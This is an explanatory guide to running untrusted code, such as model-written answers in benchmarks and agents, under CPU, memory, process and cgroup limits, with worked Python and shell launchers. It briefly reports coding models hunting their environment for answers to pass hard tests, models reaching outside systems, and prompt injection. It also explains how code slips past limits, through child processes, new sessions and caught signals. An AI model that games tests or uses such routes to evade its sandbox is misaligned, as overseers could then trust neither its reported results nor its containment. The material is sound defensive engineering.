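# Running untrusted code in a subprocess: CPU and memory limits, path checks and the escapes they miss, and what stronger isolation adds

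## What is untrusted code, and what has to be protected from it?

Untrusted code is code whose behaviour the person running it has not verified, whether a language model, a stranger or a contestant wrote it. Programming benchmarks, contest graders and AI coding agents routinely run such code. The harness is the trusted program that starts the code, limits it and reads its results, and the sandbox is the set of restrictions the code runs under. A common, lightweight arrangement runs the code in a subprocess (a separate running program with its own memory), caps its CPU time and memory, and checks that the file paths it supplies stay inside one directory. An escape is any effect of the code that the sandbox was not meant to allow.

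HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI, includes one that asks for a Python function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the right answer is 12, since positions count from zero. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates that its 12-billion-parameter model had a 17% chance of passing this problem in a single attempt. The paper judges each answer by running it against unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and check the results, because many different programs can be correct and a comparison with one reference solution would miss most of them.

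OpenAI's *human eval*, the harness that accompanies the benchmark, does this in bulk. Its documentation shows a run of 32,800 answers, 200 for each exercise, which took about sixteen minutes and marked each answer "passed", "timed out" or "failed". Nobody reads that many answers before running them. If one deletes a directory or opens a network connection, it does so on the machine of whoever started the run. The harness switches off some destructive Python functions, but OpenAI still strongly advises users to put a robust sandbox around it. OpenAI also ships the harness with the line that executes the answers disabled, so that users see the warning first.

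### What a subprocess may do

A process is a running program together with its memory and the resources it holds. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides processor time and memory among processes and controls the disks and network cards. A process can do arithmetic without the kernel's help, but it needs a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, send data or start another process. A function that adds up odd numbers needs almost no system calls, but the Python interpreter running it needs more, to load its libraries and obtain memory.

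The kernel decides many such requests by user ID, a number that stands for an account on the machine. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* distinguishes a process's real user ID, which determines who owns the process, from its effective user ID, which determines its access to resources such as shared memory, and its filesystem user ID, which determines its access to files. These IDs are normally the same. Every file has an owner, a group and permissions that specify whether the owner, the group and everybody else may read, write or execute it. When a process opens a file, the kernel checks the process's IDs against these permissions. If the check succeeds, the process receives a file descriptor, a number that identifies the open file. Later reads and writes use this number, and the kernel does not check the permissions again.

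On Linux, a harness typically starts a subprocess by calling fork and then exec. Fork creates a near-copy of the harness, called the child. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, the child starts with the same memory contents in a separate memory space, so writes by one process don't affect the other. Its CPU-time counters start at zero, and it holds copies of the parent's open file descriptors. The child then calls exec, which replaces the program in the process with another, such as a Python interpreter that loads the model's answer. The process keeps its user ID (unless the new program's file carries a mark that changes it) and every descriptor that the harness has not marked for closing. Between fork and exec, the child still runs the harness's own code, so the harness can set limits then that stay in force after exec. On Windows, a single call creates the process and loads its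 program.

A subprocess has its own memory, so a stray write in it can't corrupt the harness. But if it runs under the same user ID as the harness, by default it can do whatever that user can do. It can read the user's keys, overwrite the user's documents, connect to the network and start more programs. It can also kill the harness, because the kernel lets a process send a kill signal to others with the same user ID. According to the documentation of mistral.rs, a language model server that can also run the code its models write, turning off the sandbox gives that code full file, network and subprocess access as the server's user.

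*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 tests of things malicious code might do, for checking the environments where researchers run model-written code. When the tests ran directly on a research laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, from a plain web request to remote login, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. All of these attempts failed on Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems that isolates each job. Some tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous acts, so their results indicate what the code could have done. The paper also reports anecdotally that individual researchers run model-written code on personal laptops with few or no protections.

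### Four kinds of trouble

Untrusted code may be merely buggy. A mistake in a loop condition can keep it running forever, and a list that grows on every pass can fill the machine's memory. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's account of building a small sandbox, gives another example, a program that writes gigabytes of output while the harness waits for the time limit to expire. When a harness runs thousands of answers in a batch, one endless loop can hold up the rest, so *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests for it, gives each generated function its own timeout.

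Code can damage files by accident, and the damage remains after the code stops. A cleanup routine that starts in the wrong directory deletes the wrong files, and a script with a mistyped filename overwrites a good file. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a threat model for AI agents that manage computer clusters, lists "benign failure" alongside attacks. In a benign failure, a model's error or a feedback loop causes harm without an attacker. The paper contains no measurements, and how often this happens is still unknown.

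Code may also cheat to get a good grade without doing the exercise. It might alter the tests, recognise the test inputs and return stored answers, end early with a status that the harness counts as success, or fetch the finished solution from somewhere on the machine. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model tested on 20 deliberately hard tasks from large open-source projects searched its surroundings for the answer, although the test environment no longer held it. Such searches were rare on easy problems.

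The remaining kind is code that someone wrote, or steered a model into writing, to attack. An attacker who steers a model does not need to submit any code. Rabin and colleagues point to developers who could train a poisoned model to insert malicious code into its completions, and to users who could manipulate a model's input, known as prompt injection. In Podala Narasimha's threat model, the attacker only needs to control something that an agent reads, such as a log line, a ticket or a web page. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers filtering insufficient because attackers can craft prompts that evade it, and concludes that all model-written code counts as untrusted. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that models under test had reached real outside systems.

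Accidental and deliberate damage can look the same at the level of system calls, because deleting a file by mistake makes the same request as deleting it on purpose. Accidents usually happen through ordinary operations, so blocking those operations stops most of them. Protection against an attacker has to be more complete, because the attacker can try one method after another until one works.

### Four things to protect

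Chen and colleagues wanted their sandbox to keep programs from modifying the host (the machine that runs them) or its network, gaining a lasting foothold there, reaching sensitive resources, or copying data out. Those goals cover the host's files and secrets. The host's availability (its ability to keep serving other programs and users) and the truth of the reported result also need protection.

Buggy code most directly threatens availability, and losing availability can also spoil results. OpenAI warns that when a machine runs short of memory during an evaluation, some correct programs may fail.

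Secrets include keys, passwords and access tokens and, in a grader, the hidden tests and other people's submissions. Untrusted code can have easier access to secrets than the operator expects. Dyff passed most of Rabin and colleagues' checks, but they still found keys and network addresses in its environment variables, the named values that a process passes on to the programs it starts. Gast, Felix and colleagues explain in *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems* that if a grader leaks the token for the store that holds its test environment, a student can download that environment and extract the hidden tests. If the token also grants write access, the student can change the environment.

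Files need protection from being changed as much as from being read. *Sandbox mechanics*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a job under test that can write to a code repository and so can rewrite the evidence. The slides recommend giving the job a read-only copy of the source and a separate scratch directory for anything it has to build.

A result can be false without any tampering. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compared two harnesses, a local sandbox on the training workers and a backend called CES, on the same generated programs with a time limit of 0.1 seconds. The local sandbox inflated the share of problems solved at the first attempt by a factor of between 20 and 50, depending on the model. It also ranked a 7-billion-parameter baseline above the version trained to write faster code, the reverse of what the calibrated measurements showed.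 In the local sandbox, the parent process detects a timeout while it waits for a reply, so on a busy machine it can detect an overrun late and let a slow program pass. A false result then harms whatever depends on it, such as a published score, a student's grade or, where the result serves as a training reward, the next version of the model.

### Who runs untrusted code today

Automatic judging is much older than language models. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (2017) traces it to Stanford University in 1961, and says a judge should resist attacks such as forcing a very long compilation, changing the testing environment and accessing restricted resources. Forišek, in *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, argued that a contest system should be designed like any other secure IT system. Mareš (2021), in *Security of Grading Systems*, likewise assumes that graders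 have to run potentially malicious code. Contest organisers have built their own sandboxes to run it.

Universities do the same with whole classes, and not very securely. Gast and colleagues examined 11 test systems in use between October 2023 and February 2024, some for courses with several hundred students. They found 13 types of security issue and managed to compromise all 11 systems, although most already used the containers or virtual machines that earlier work had recommended. Seven relied on continuous-integration software, which builds and tests code automatically whenever a developer changes it. This software is designed for trusted developers, and students submitting work for a grade can't be trusted in the same way. The sample comes from one university, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each flaw is elsewhere.

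Code benchmarks have moved beyond single functions. In Gui's tests, the model works on a whole repository and issues commands over many rounds, so the harness executes untrusted instructions long before there is an answer to grade. In reinforcement learning on code, the training system repeatedly runs the model's code, turns the outcome into a reward and uses it to adjust the model. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, gives each trial its own sandbox and includes measures to keep the reward accurate. A privileged program that the agent cannot modify controls the network, the system hides the repository's history while the agent works, and the test dependencies come packaged with the task so that grading does not depend on the outside network.

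Coding agents, which write and run code on a user's behalf, vary most in how they isolate that code. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of agents' source code, found that isolation ranged upwards from none at all and that interactive agents had no agreed standard. One agent has a language model score the risk of each action from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. Another, mini-swe-agent, runs commands in separate shell processes without a container. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, compares Codex-style agents with Claude Code. Codex-style agents run each task in a cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, restricted network access and resource quotas, while Claude Code has permission modes that range from full autonomy to user approval of every tool call. Approval protects the user only if someone reads and understands the command, whereas a sandbox restricts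 commands even when nobody has read them.

### Which measure suits which trouble

A measure that protects against one threat may do nothing about another. According to UT Austin's slides, a timeout alone cannot prevent memory exhaustion or a flood of new processes. Even a strict memory cap will not stop code from reading a password file.

| Kind of trouble | Chiefly at risk | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
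| Merely buggy code | Availability, and the results of other programs on the same machine | Caps on CPU time, memory, output and number of processes, together with a deadline by the clock |
| Accidental damage to files | Files | A separate user ID, read-only copies of whatever the code must read, one scratch directory for writing |
| Tampering with grading | Truth of the reported result | Hidden tests, reference answers and scoring kept where the code can neither read nor change them |
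| Code written or steered to attack | All four | All of the above, plus no secrets in the sandbox, no network access by default and a stronger barrier between the code and the host's kernel |

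## How do you limit the CPU time and memory of one subprocess?

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, a harness can limit a subprocess's resource use with the setrlimit system call. Each limit caps one process's use of one resource, such as CPU seconds or bytes of memory. The kernel enforces the limits while the process runs, so the harness does not have to keep measuring usage. None of the limits covers elapsed time, so the harness also needs its own timer.

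### Soft and hard limits

Every resource has a soft limit, which the kernel enforces, and a hard limit, which caps the soft limit. According to Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)*, an unprivileged process may set its soft limit anywhere from zero to the hard limit. It may also lower its hard limit, but it cannot raise it again. If such a process lowers its hard limit from 60 CPU seconds to 6 and then tries to raise it to 7, the call fails with a permission error. Python's *resource* module reports this as a ValueError.

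According to *Limiting Resource Usage*, in Sourceware's GNU C Library manual, a process can generally raise its soft limit at will but cannot get around its hard limit. A soft limit alone therefore does not restrain untrusted code. If a harness sets a soft memory limit of 512 MiB and leaves the hard limit at infinity, the code can undo the restriction with one call. For memory and file sizes, the harness should set both limits to the same value. For CPU time, setting the hard limit slightly above the soft limit gives a program a moment to save its work and exit.

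The one-way rule lets a trusted program give up rights and then hand the process over to untrusted code. The rule does not apply to privileged processes. On Linux, a process with CAP_SYS_RESOURCE, one of the separate powers that make up root's authority, can change either value freely. Root normally has this power, so untrusted code that runs as root can lift its own limits.

The child process inherits the harness's limits at fork and can change its own copy without affecting the harness. Limits persist through exec, so those the child sets between fork and exec apply to the untrusted program from its first instruction.

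Linux also has prlimit, a call that can change the limits of another running process. The caller needs CAP_SYS_RESOURCE or the same user and group IDs as the target. Untrusted code that shares the harness's IDs can lower the harness's limits, which is another reason to run that code under a separate user ID.

### What each limit caps

Some limits work by sending the process a signal, which is a notice that interrupts it. A program can catch most signals by supplying a function, called a handler, for the kernel to run. No program can catch SIGKILL, which ends the process at once.

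| Limit | What it caps on Linux | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLIMIT_CPU | CPU seconds used by the process | SIGXCPU at the soft limit, SIGKILL at the hard limit |
| RLIMIT_AS | Address space, in bytes | Requests for more memory fail |
| RLIMIT_DATA | The program's data and its heap (memory it requests while running) | Requests for more memory fail |
| RLIMIT_STACK | The stack, which holds the local data of function calls | SIGSEGV, which normally kills the process |
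| RLIMIT_FSIZE | The size of any one file the process writes | SIGXFSZ, or a failed write if the program catches the signal |
| RLIMIT_NOFILE | File descriptor numbers | Opening another file or connection fails |
| RLIMIT_CORE | The memory image (core file) saved after a crash | The kernel truncates the file, and at 0 writes none |
| RLIMIT_NPROC | Processes and threads belonging to the user | Starting another one fails |
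| RLIMIT_RSS | Nothing on current kernels | Nothing |

RLIMIT_FSIZE applies to each file separately. With a limit of 10 MiB, a program can still fill a disk by writing thousands of 10 MiB files. Preventing that requires a disk quota or a small, separate file system for the program. RLIMIT_NOFILE doesn't help, because it limits how many descriptors a process holds at one time, not how many files it creates. A limit of 64 allows descriptors 0 to 63, and standard input, output and error normally take up 0, 1 and 2.

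RLIMIT_NPROC is set per process, but the kernel compares it with the number of processes and threads that already exist under the same real user ID. If the harness's account is running 200 threads and the harness gives a subprocess a limit of 50, the subprocess can't start another process or thread. The kernel does not enforce this limit for root (real user ID 0) or for processes that hold CAP_SYS_RESOURCE or the broad administrative capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

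Before version 4.7, Linux did not apply RLIMIT_DATA to mmap, the system call C libraries usually use to get large blocks of memory. In *limiting memory usage for a single process in osx darwin*, Hinshaw (2013) set RLIMIT_DATA to 32 MB and requested a 64 MB block, and the request succeeded on both Red Hat Linux and OS X. Linux now counts mmap towards the limit, so the same request should fail on a current kernel.

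No resource limit on current Linux directly caps a process's physical memory. RLIMIT_RSS is named for the resident set, the part of a process's memory that occupies physical RAM, but it had an effect only in Linux 2.4 before release 2.4.30, and even there it influenced only one kind of advisory call. A harness that wants to cap physical memory can use control groups, which count the memory of all processes in a group together.

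The remaining limits seldom matter to a grader. RLIMIT_MEMLOCK caps the memory that a process may pin in RAM. RLIMIT_MSGQUEUE and RLIMIT_SIGPENDING cap message queues and queued signals per user. RLIMIT_NICE, RLIMIT_RTPRIO and RLIMIT_RTTIME concern scheduling priority.

### CPU time is not elapsed time

CPU time is the time a processor spends running the program's own code or kernel code on its behalf. It stops accumulating when the process sleeps, waits for the network or queues for a free processor. A program that sleeps for an hour uses almost no CPU time, so RLIMIT_CPU won't stop it. The harness also needs a wall-clock timeout, which limits the time elapsed since the program started.

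CPU time can also add up faster than elapsed (wall) time, because all threads of a process count toward one limit. A program that keeps four cores busy uses 5 CPU seconds in 1.25 seconds of wall time. Sandbox2, Google's library for running C++ code under restrictions, has separate settings for CPU time and wall time. Google's *Adjust Limits* gives sample values of 300 seconds for CPU time and 120 seconds for wall time. With those values, a program reaches the CPU limit first only if it keeps more than two and a half cores busy on average, so a single-threaded program always reaches the wall-time limit first.

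For grading, CPU time is usually a fairer measure than wall-clock time because it depends less on what else the machine is doing. If two busy programs share one core, each needs about ten seconds of wall-clock time to get five seconds of CPU time. A wall-clock limit close to the CPU limit would therefore fail correct programs when the machine is busy. It is common to combine a tight CPU limit with a looser wall-clock limit that catches programs that sleep or hang.

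RLIMIT_CPU counts in whole seconds, and Linux treats a limit of 0 as 1 second. To enforce a fractional limit, such as the 0.1 seconds used in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a harness has to measure CPU time itself. Linux also returns no error when setting RLIMIT_CPU fails, so it's safer to read the limit back afterward.

### Address space is not memory in use

RLIMIT_AS caps a process's address space, the total range of memory addresses it has reserved. When a program requests memory, the kernel normally just records that the addresses are reserved. It supplies physical memory one small page at a time, when the program first accesses each page. A program can reserve 1 GiB, write to 10 MiB of it and occupy little more than 10 MiB of RAM.

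That program fails under a 512 MiB address-space limit, although it would have used very little memory. Many programs reserve far more than they use, because reserving memory takes few resources and a large unbroken range is convenient to manage. On many Linux systems, each new thread reserves 8 MiB for its stack, so 64 threads reach 512 MiB before they have stored anything. Some memory allocators reserve much larger ranges. *Sporadic crash in xzm_main_malloc_zone_init_range_groups when spawning large binaries (macOS 26.3.1)*, a report by a developer who disassembled that system's allocator, says that it reserves 24 GiB when a program starts.

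The limit still helps, because a process can't fill more memory than it has addresses for. But it also causes some harmless programs to fail, and a grader may record these as wrong answers. The harness can raise the limit until the language's normal reservations fit (Google's sample value is 4 GiB), but then a faulty program can use more real memory too. A control group avoids this tradeoff by counting memory in use.

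### A worked launcher

The following example allows 5 seconds of CPU time (with a hard limit of 6 seconds), 512 MiB of address space, 10 MiB per file and 10 seconds of wall-clock time. One of its two parts, the launcher, is a short trusted script that sets limits on itself and then calls exec, which replaces it with the untrusted program in the same process.

```python
# launch.py
import os, resource, sys

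MiB = 1024 * 1024
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (5, 6))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (512 * MiB, 512 * MiB))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, (10 * MiB, 10 * MiB))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CORE, (0, 0))
os.execv(sys.executable, [sys.executable, sys.argv[1]])
```

The harness starts the launcher, sends its output to a file and keeps the time.

```python
# harness.py
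import subprocess, sys

def run(answer, log):
    with open(log, "wb") as out:
        child = subprocess.Popen(
            [sys.executable, "launch.py", answer],
            stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, stdout=out, stderr=out)
        try:
            return child.wait(timeout=10)
        except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
            child.kill()
            child.wait()
            return "wall-clock limit"
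```

If a call to setrlimit fails, the launcher stops with an exception and the untrusted program never starts. The launcher's CPU time counts towards the 5 seconds because exec does not reset the counter, but starting Python normally takes a small fraction of a second.

A program that repeats an empty loop forever, with a core to itself, reaches 5 CPU seconds after about 5 seconds of elapsed time, and the kernel sends SIGXCPU. The program has no handler, so the signal ends it. Python's `subprocess` module returns −N when signal N ended the child, and SIGXCPU is number 24 on most Linux machines, so `run` returns −24. On a crowded machine where the loop gets less than half a core, the 10-second wall-clock limit runs out first and `run` returns "wall-clock limit".

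**A program that catches SIGXCPU** runs the same loop but has installed a handler that does nothing. At 5 CPU seconds the kernel sends SIGXCPU and raises the soft limit by one second. The handler runs, and the loop continues. At 6 CPU seconds the process reaches its hard limit and the kernel sends SIGKILL, so the return code is −9. If the hard limit had been 60, the program would have received SIGXCPU every CPU second and kept running until the wall-clock timeout killed it. The Linux man-pages warn that other systems treat a process that continues past its soft limit differently.

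**A program that sleeps for an hour** uses almost no CPU time, so it reaches neither CPU limit. After 10 seconds, `wait` raises `TimeoutExpired` but does not kill the child. The harness must kill it and then wait again to collect the dead process. This kills only the process that the harness started, so any programs which that process started can keep running.

If a program limited to 512 MiB of address space asks for a 1 GiB block, the kernel refuses the request without sending a signal. In Python, the refusal raises MemoryError. A program that doesn't catch the error exits with status 1, the same status as after any other uncaught exception, while one that catches it can continue with less memory. A C program that doesn't check for the refusal usually crashes when it tries to use the block.

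The harness can't tell from the status alone why the child died. SIGKILL may come from the hard CPU limit, an administrator, or the kernel when the whole machine runs out of memory. A program can also send itself a signal or exit with any status. A grader that needs to report "time limit exceeded" reliably should also check the CPU time the kernel recorded for the child.

### Captured output needs its own cap

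The example writes the program's output to a file so that RLIMIT_FSIZE limits its size. Once the file reaches 10 MiB, further writes fail or SIGXFSZ ends the program. Python programs ignore SIGXFSZ by default, so the write fails with an ordinary error.

Many harnesses instead collect output through a pipe, a channel in memory that one process writes to and another reads from. RLIMIT_FSIZE does not apply to a pipe, which is not a file on disk. *Running Untrusted Python Code* describes its file-size limit as protection against an endless stream to standard output, but its harness reads that stream through `communicate`, Python's usual method for collecting output from pipes, so the limit would not stop the stream.

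The program's output can still exhaust the harness's memory. `communicate` keeps everything it reads in the harness's memory until the program ends, and the harness has no 512 MiB limit. A program that prints a gigabyte per second could put 10 GB there before a 10-second timeout expired. Python's documentation warns against using `communicate` when the amount of data is large or unlimited.

A harness that needs a pipe can read it in small pieces, count the bytes and kill the child when the count passes a cap. A pipe holds a limited amount of data, and a program that fills it stops until something reads from it. If the harness is blocked in `wait` instead of reading the pipe, neither process can proceed, and a correct program that prints a lot is recorded as a timeout.

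### The hazard of preexec_fn

A shorter way to set the limits in Python is to put the four setrlimit calls in a function and pass it to `Popen` as `preexec_fn`. Python calls the function in the child after fork and just before exec, so you don't need the launcher. According to Python's documentation, `preexec_fn` is unsafe in programs that use threads, because the child can deadlock, or wait forever.

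The child can hang because fork copies all of the harness's memory but only the thread that called fork. The copied memory includes locks, which threads use to take turns with shared data. If another thread holds the memory allocator's lock at the moment of the fork, the child gets a locked copy without the thread that would have released it. When the function in the child needs that lock, it waits forever.

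The harness's 10-second timeout doesn't help when a child gets stuck in `preexec_fn`, because the harness never reaches the line that starts it. `Popen` passes errors from the child back to the harness, so it doesn't return until the child has either reached exec or reported a failure. A stuck child does neither, so the harness hangs inside `Popen`. The fault depends on what other threads were doing at one instant, so a harness can run thousands of answers correctly before it appears.

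Smith (2019), a developer of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, proposed removing the `preexec_fn` parameter in version 3.11. He argued that under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, running the interpreter in a forked child before exec is entirely unsafe. The parameter is still in the documentation. A comment in CPython's source code, reproduced in the forum thread *Why preexec_fn in subprocess.Popen may lead to deadlock?*, describes using it as asking Python "to use hope as a strategy to avoid deadlock". Pylint, a program that checks Python code for likely mistakes, flags every use. If the parameter is unavoidable, Pylint's *subprocess-popen-preexec-fn / W1509* recommends keeping the function trivial and calling into as few libraries as possible.

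`Popen` now has separate parameters for most of what people used `preexec_fn` to do. They set the user ID, groups and default file permissions, and can put the child in a new session or process group. None of them sets resource limits, so a harness has to set those another way.

- A launcher such as `launch.py` runs in a fresh process after exec, with none of the harness's threads or locks. It costs one extra interpreter start per answer.
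- A shell can do the same job with its built-in `ulimit` command, followed by exec.
- The harness can start the program and then apply limits from outside with prlimit. The program runs without them for a moment, and a process that it starts in that moment keeps the old limits.
- The harness can lower its own limits before it starts any subprocess, and every child inherits them. An unprivileged harness then can't raise its own hard limits again.

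*Running Untrusted Python Code* uses a variant of the launcher in which a fresh process sets its own limits and then runs the guest code with Python's built-in `exec` function. Unlike the Unix `exec` calls, this function does not replace the running program. This avoids starting another interpreter, but the guest code shares an interpreter and its memory with the script that set the limits.

### The same limits on macOS

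macOS has setrlimit too, and most of the names match, but the address-space limit behaves very differently. On OS X 10.8, the header file that defines the limits made RLIMIT_RSS another name for RLIMIT_AS. Hinshaw set that limit to 32 MB and asked for 64 MB. Linux refused the request, while OS X accepted the limit and granted the memory anyway. Apple's *kern_resource.c*, the kernel's source file for these calls in its 2020 version, has specific code for the limits on CPU time, data, stack, descriptors, processes and locked memory, but none for address space.

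On newer Macs, the call to set a memory limit can itself fail. Moshe reports in *macOS Sonoma m1* that the kernel on an M1 Mac rejected every RLIMIT_RSS value up to about 418 GB as invalid, and that macOS Ventura behaved almost identically. The threshold may exist because a process on these machines already has that much address space reserved when it starts, but the post has no reply from Apple. If RLIMIT_AS is still an alias for RLIMIT_RSS, setting it to 512 MiB would fail too.

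`launch.py` would then stop with a ValueError before running any answer, and the harness would receive status 1 every time, so every answer would appear to have failed. The error text may not help. Iwamoto (2020), in *ValueError when using resource.setrlimit on macOS Catalina*, got the message "current limit exceeds maximum limit" after setting the stack limit to the value it already had. A benchmark run on a Mac should therefore begin with a known-correct program, so that a broken launcher is not mistaken for a weak model.

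macOS does stop runaway memory use eventually, but far too late for a grader. Elliott (2025), in *Zsh kills Python process with plenty of available VM*, an answer from an Apple engineer, explains that the kernel caps the total swap space (disk space that stands in for RAM) at a size that depends on the machine's RAM. His test program reached about 45 GB before the system killed it. When he filled memory with repeated values, which macOS can compress, it reached about 88 GB. The cap covers the whole machine, so many smaller processes can exhaust it together.

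On macOS, the kernel sends SIGXCPU when a process reaches the soft CPU limit. In Apple's 2020 source, the code that sets the CPU timer uses only the soft limit, so a program that catches the signal may continue past 6 seconds until the harness's wall-clock timeout stops it. On a Mac, that timeout is the only time limit in the example that a harness can rely on, and a dependable memory cap requires running Linux in a virtual machine.

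## What happens when the code starts more processes?

`launch.py` allows a program 512 MiB of address space and 5 seconds of CPU time. Any process that the program starts inherits both limits, but the kernel compares each process only with its own usage. A program that becomes 64 processes may therefore use:

- 64 × 512 MiB = 32 GiB of memory
- 64 × 5 seconds = 320 seconds of CPU time

On a machine with 32 free cores, the 64 processes can use all 320 CPU seconds within the harness's 10-second deadline. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017) write in *Reliable benchmarking* that under limits set with setrlimit, a program with n child processes could use n times the memory and CPU time allowed.

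A program can evade a CPU limit even if its processes run one at a time. Each child's CPU counter starts at zero, so a program that hands its work to a new child every 4 seconds never reaches a 5-second limit.

Many harmless programs start other processes. A compiler may run a preprocessor and a linker, and a test runner may start several workers. If an exercise needs only one process, the harness can forbid others, as the contest sandbox isolate does by default. Mareš and Blackham warn in *ISOLATE(1)* that isolate's time and memory limits do not work with multiple processes unless the operator turns on control groups. RLIMIT_NPROC can cap the number of processes if each run has its own user ID, but a cap of 64 still permits the 32 GiB above.

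### Killing the descendants too

When the deadline passes, `child.kill()` ends only the direct child. Any processes it started keep running, and the kernel assigns them a new parent. They take processor time and memory from the next answers in the batch, and they can still change files. If one of them holds open the write end of an output pipe, a harness that reads until the pipe closes will keep waiting. A program can also exit normally and leave a process in the background, so the harness should clean up after every run, not only after a timeout.

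Linux lets a process arrange to receive a signal when its parent dies. According to the Linux manual page on fork, the kernel resets this setting in every new child. If the launcher sets this up, it covers the first process but none of that process's descendants.

A process group is a set of processes that can receive a signal together. New children join their parent's group. According to Arch Linux's *kill(2)*, a positive number passed to the kill system call identifies one process, while a number below −1 identifies a whole group. The subprocess normally belongs to the harness's group, so a signal to that group would kill the harness too. The harness can avoid this by passing `start_new_session=True` to `Popen`, which puts the subprocess in a new session (a collection of process groups) and a new group. It can then call `os.killpg(child.pid, signal.SIGKILL)` instead of `child.kill()`.

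Killing the process group stops most compilers, shell commands and test workers that a program leaves behind. It misses any descendant that has started its own session, because starting a session also puts the process in a new group. According to Linux man-pages' *setsid(2)*, a process that already leads a group can't start a session, but a newly forked child never leads a group, so it can. Background services routinely start their own sessions to keep running after the user logs out. Beyer and colleagues consider process groups unreliable for tracking children because any process can change its group.

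The harness could instead list all descendants and kill them one by one. However, a program may start processes faster than the harness can kill them, and a process whose parent has exited no longer appears as a descendant. Both can happen by accident, for example through a bug in the code a program uses to restart its crashed workers.

Another way to find the processes is to give each run its own user ID. A small trusted program running under that ID can then call kill with −1 as the process ID, and the kernel signals every process the program has permission to signal, whatever its group or session.

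### Placing a run in a control group

A control group is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel measures and limits together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation of the current version, describes the groups as a tree of directories, usually under `/sys/fs/cgroup`. Creating a directory creates a group, and writing to the files inside changes its settings. Every process belongs to exactly one group in the tree, and its new children start in the same group. A process that changes its process group or session stays in its control group.

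In this example, an administrator has set aside the group `grader` for the harness and made the CPU, memory and process-count controls available to it. These commands prepare a group for one run:

```sh
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/grader
echo "+cpu +memory +pids" > cgroup.subtree_control
mkdir run1
echo 536870912       > run1/memory.max
echo 0               > run1/memory.swap.max
echo 1               > run1/memory.oom.group
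echo 64              > run1/pids.max
echo "100000 100000" > run1/cpu.max
```

The second line turns on the controls for groups inside `grader`. From then on, `grader` can't hold processes directly, so the harness must run in another group.

To place a process in `run1`, a program writes its process ID to `run1/cgroup.procs`. The launcher should do this for itself just before exec. If the harness moves the process later, any children the process has already started stay in the old group, and the memory it has already used still counts towards that group.

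The launcher needs write access to these files, but the untrusted code must not have it, because it could then raise its own limits or move itself to another group. The launcher should start with the necessary privileges, join the group, and switch to an unprivileged user ID reserved for the run before it calls exec.

| File | Value in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.max` | 536870912 (512 MiB) | Caps the memory in use by the whole group |
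| `memory.swap.max` | 0 | Keeps the group's data out of swap space |
| `memory.oom.group` | 1 | Makes the kernel kill the whole group when it runs out of memory |
| `pids.max` | 64 | Caps the number of processes and threads |
| `cpu.max` | 100000 100000 | Allows 100,000 microseconds of CPU time in every 100,000 microseconds |
| `cgroup.kill` | 1, written when the run ends | Kills every process in the group and in any groups below it |

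The cgroup setting `memory.max` limits the memory a group of processes uses, not its address space. When the group reaches the cap, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached copies of files. If that fails, it kills a process in the group, whereas RLIMIT_AS only makes requests for memory fail.

`memory.max` does not limit swap, so by default a group could fill its 512 MiB of RAM and then all the swap space on the machine. Setting `memory.swap.max` to 0 prevents this.

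When the processes run out of memory, the kernel by default may kill only one and leave the rest. The survivors may then crash, hang or start a replacement that runs out of memory again. With `memory.oom.group` set to 1, the kernel kills them all, except any with an out-of-memory adjustment of −1000. Administrators give this value to essential services, and child processes inherit it, so a harness that has it must reset it before starting untrusted code.

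With `pids.max` set to 64, the kernel refuses to start another process or thread once the group contains 64 in total. Unlike RLIMIT_NPROC, `pids.max` doesn't count what the same user is running outside the group. The cap stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. Heo explains that a fork bomb is likely to use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. The cap must leave room for the threads that some language runtimes start even for a trivial program.

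Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup, including those that have started their own sessions and any being forked at that moment. The harness can then wait until the `populated` entry in `cgroup.events` is 0 and remove the cgroup's directory. On kernels without `cgroup.kill`, the harness can freeze the cgroup, send SIGKILL to each process and then unfreeze the cgroup.

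### CPU rates and CPU budgets

`cpu.max` contains two numbers, a quota and a period. It limits how fast a group uses CPU time, but not how much it uses in total. A group limited to one core's worth of time can still use 86,400 CPU seconds in a day. A total budget therefore needs a deadline as well:

CPU seconds ≤ (quota ÷ period) × elapsed seconds

If the quota and period are both 100,000 microseconds and the deadline is 10 seconds, the bound is (100,000 ÷ 100,000) × 10 = 10 CPU seconds. The actual total can be slightly higher because the run may start or end partway through a period. The optional `cpu.max.burst` setting allows short bursts above the quota, but it defaults to 0.

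The 64 processes now share 512 MiB instead of 32 GiB, an average of 8 MiB each. If they try to use more than 512 MiB in total, the kernel kills all of them. If they need little memory and only compute, they share one core's worth of time and use about 0.16 CPU seconds each before the deadline, or about 10 in total instead of 320. None comes near its own 5-second limit.

To lower the total to 5 CPU seconds, the harness could halve the quota (0.5 × 10 = 5), but an ordinary single-threaded program would then run at half speed. It could halve the deadline instead, but a correct program might time out on a busy machine. Or it could leave both alone and regularly read `usage_usec` in the group's `cpu.stat` file, which gives the CPU time used by all the group's processes so far. When the figure passes 5,000,000 microseconds, the harness kills the group.

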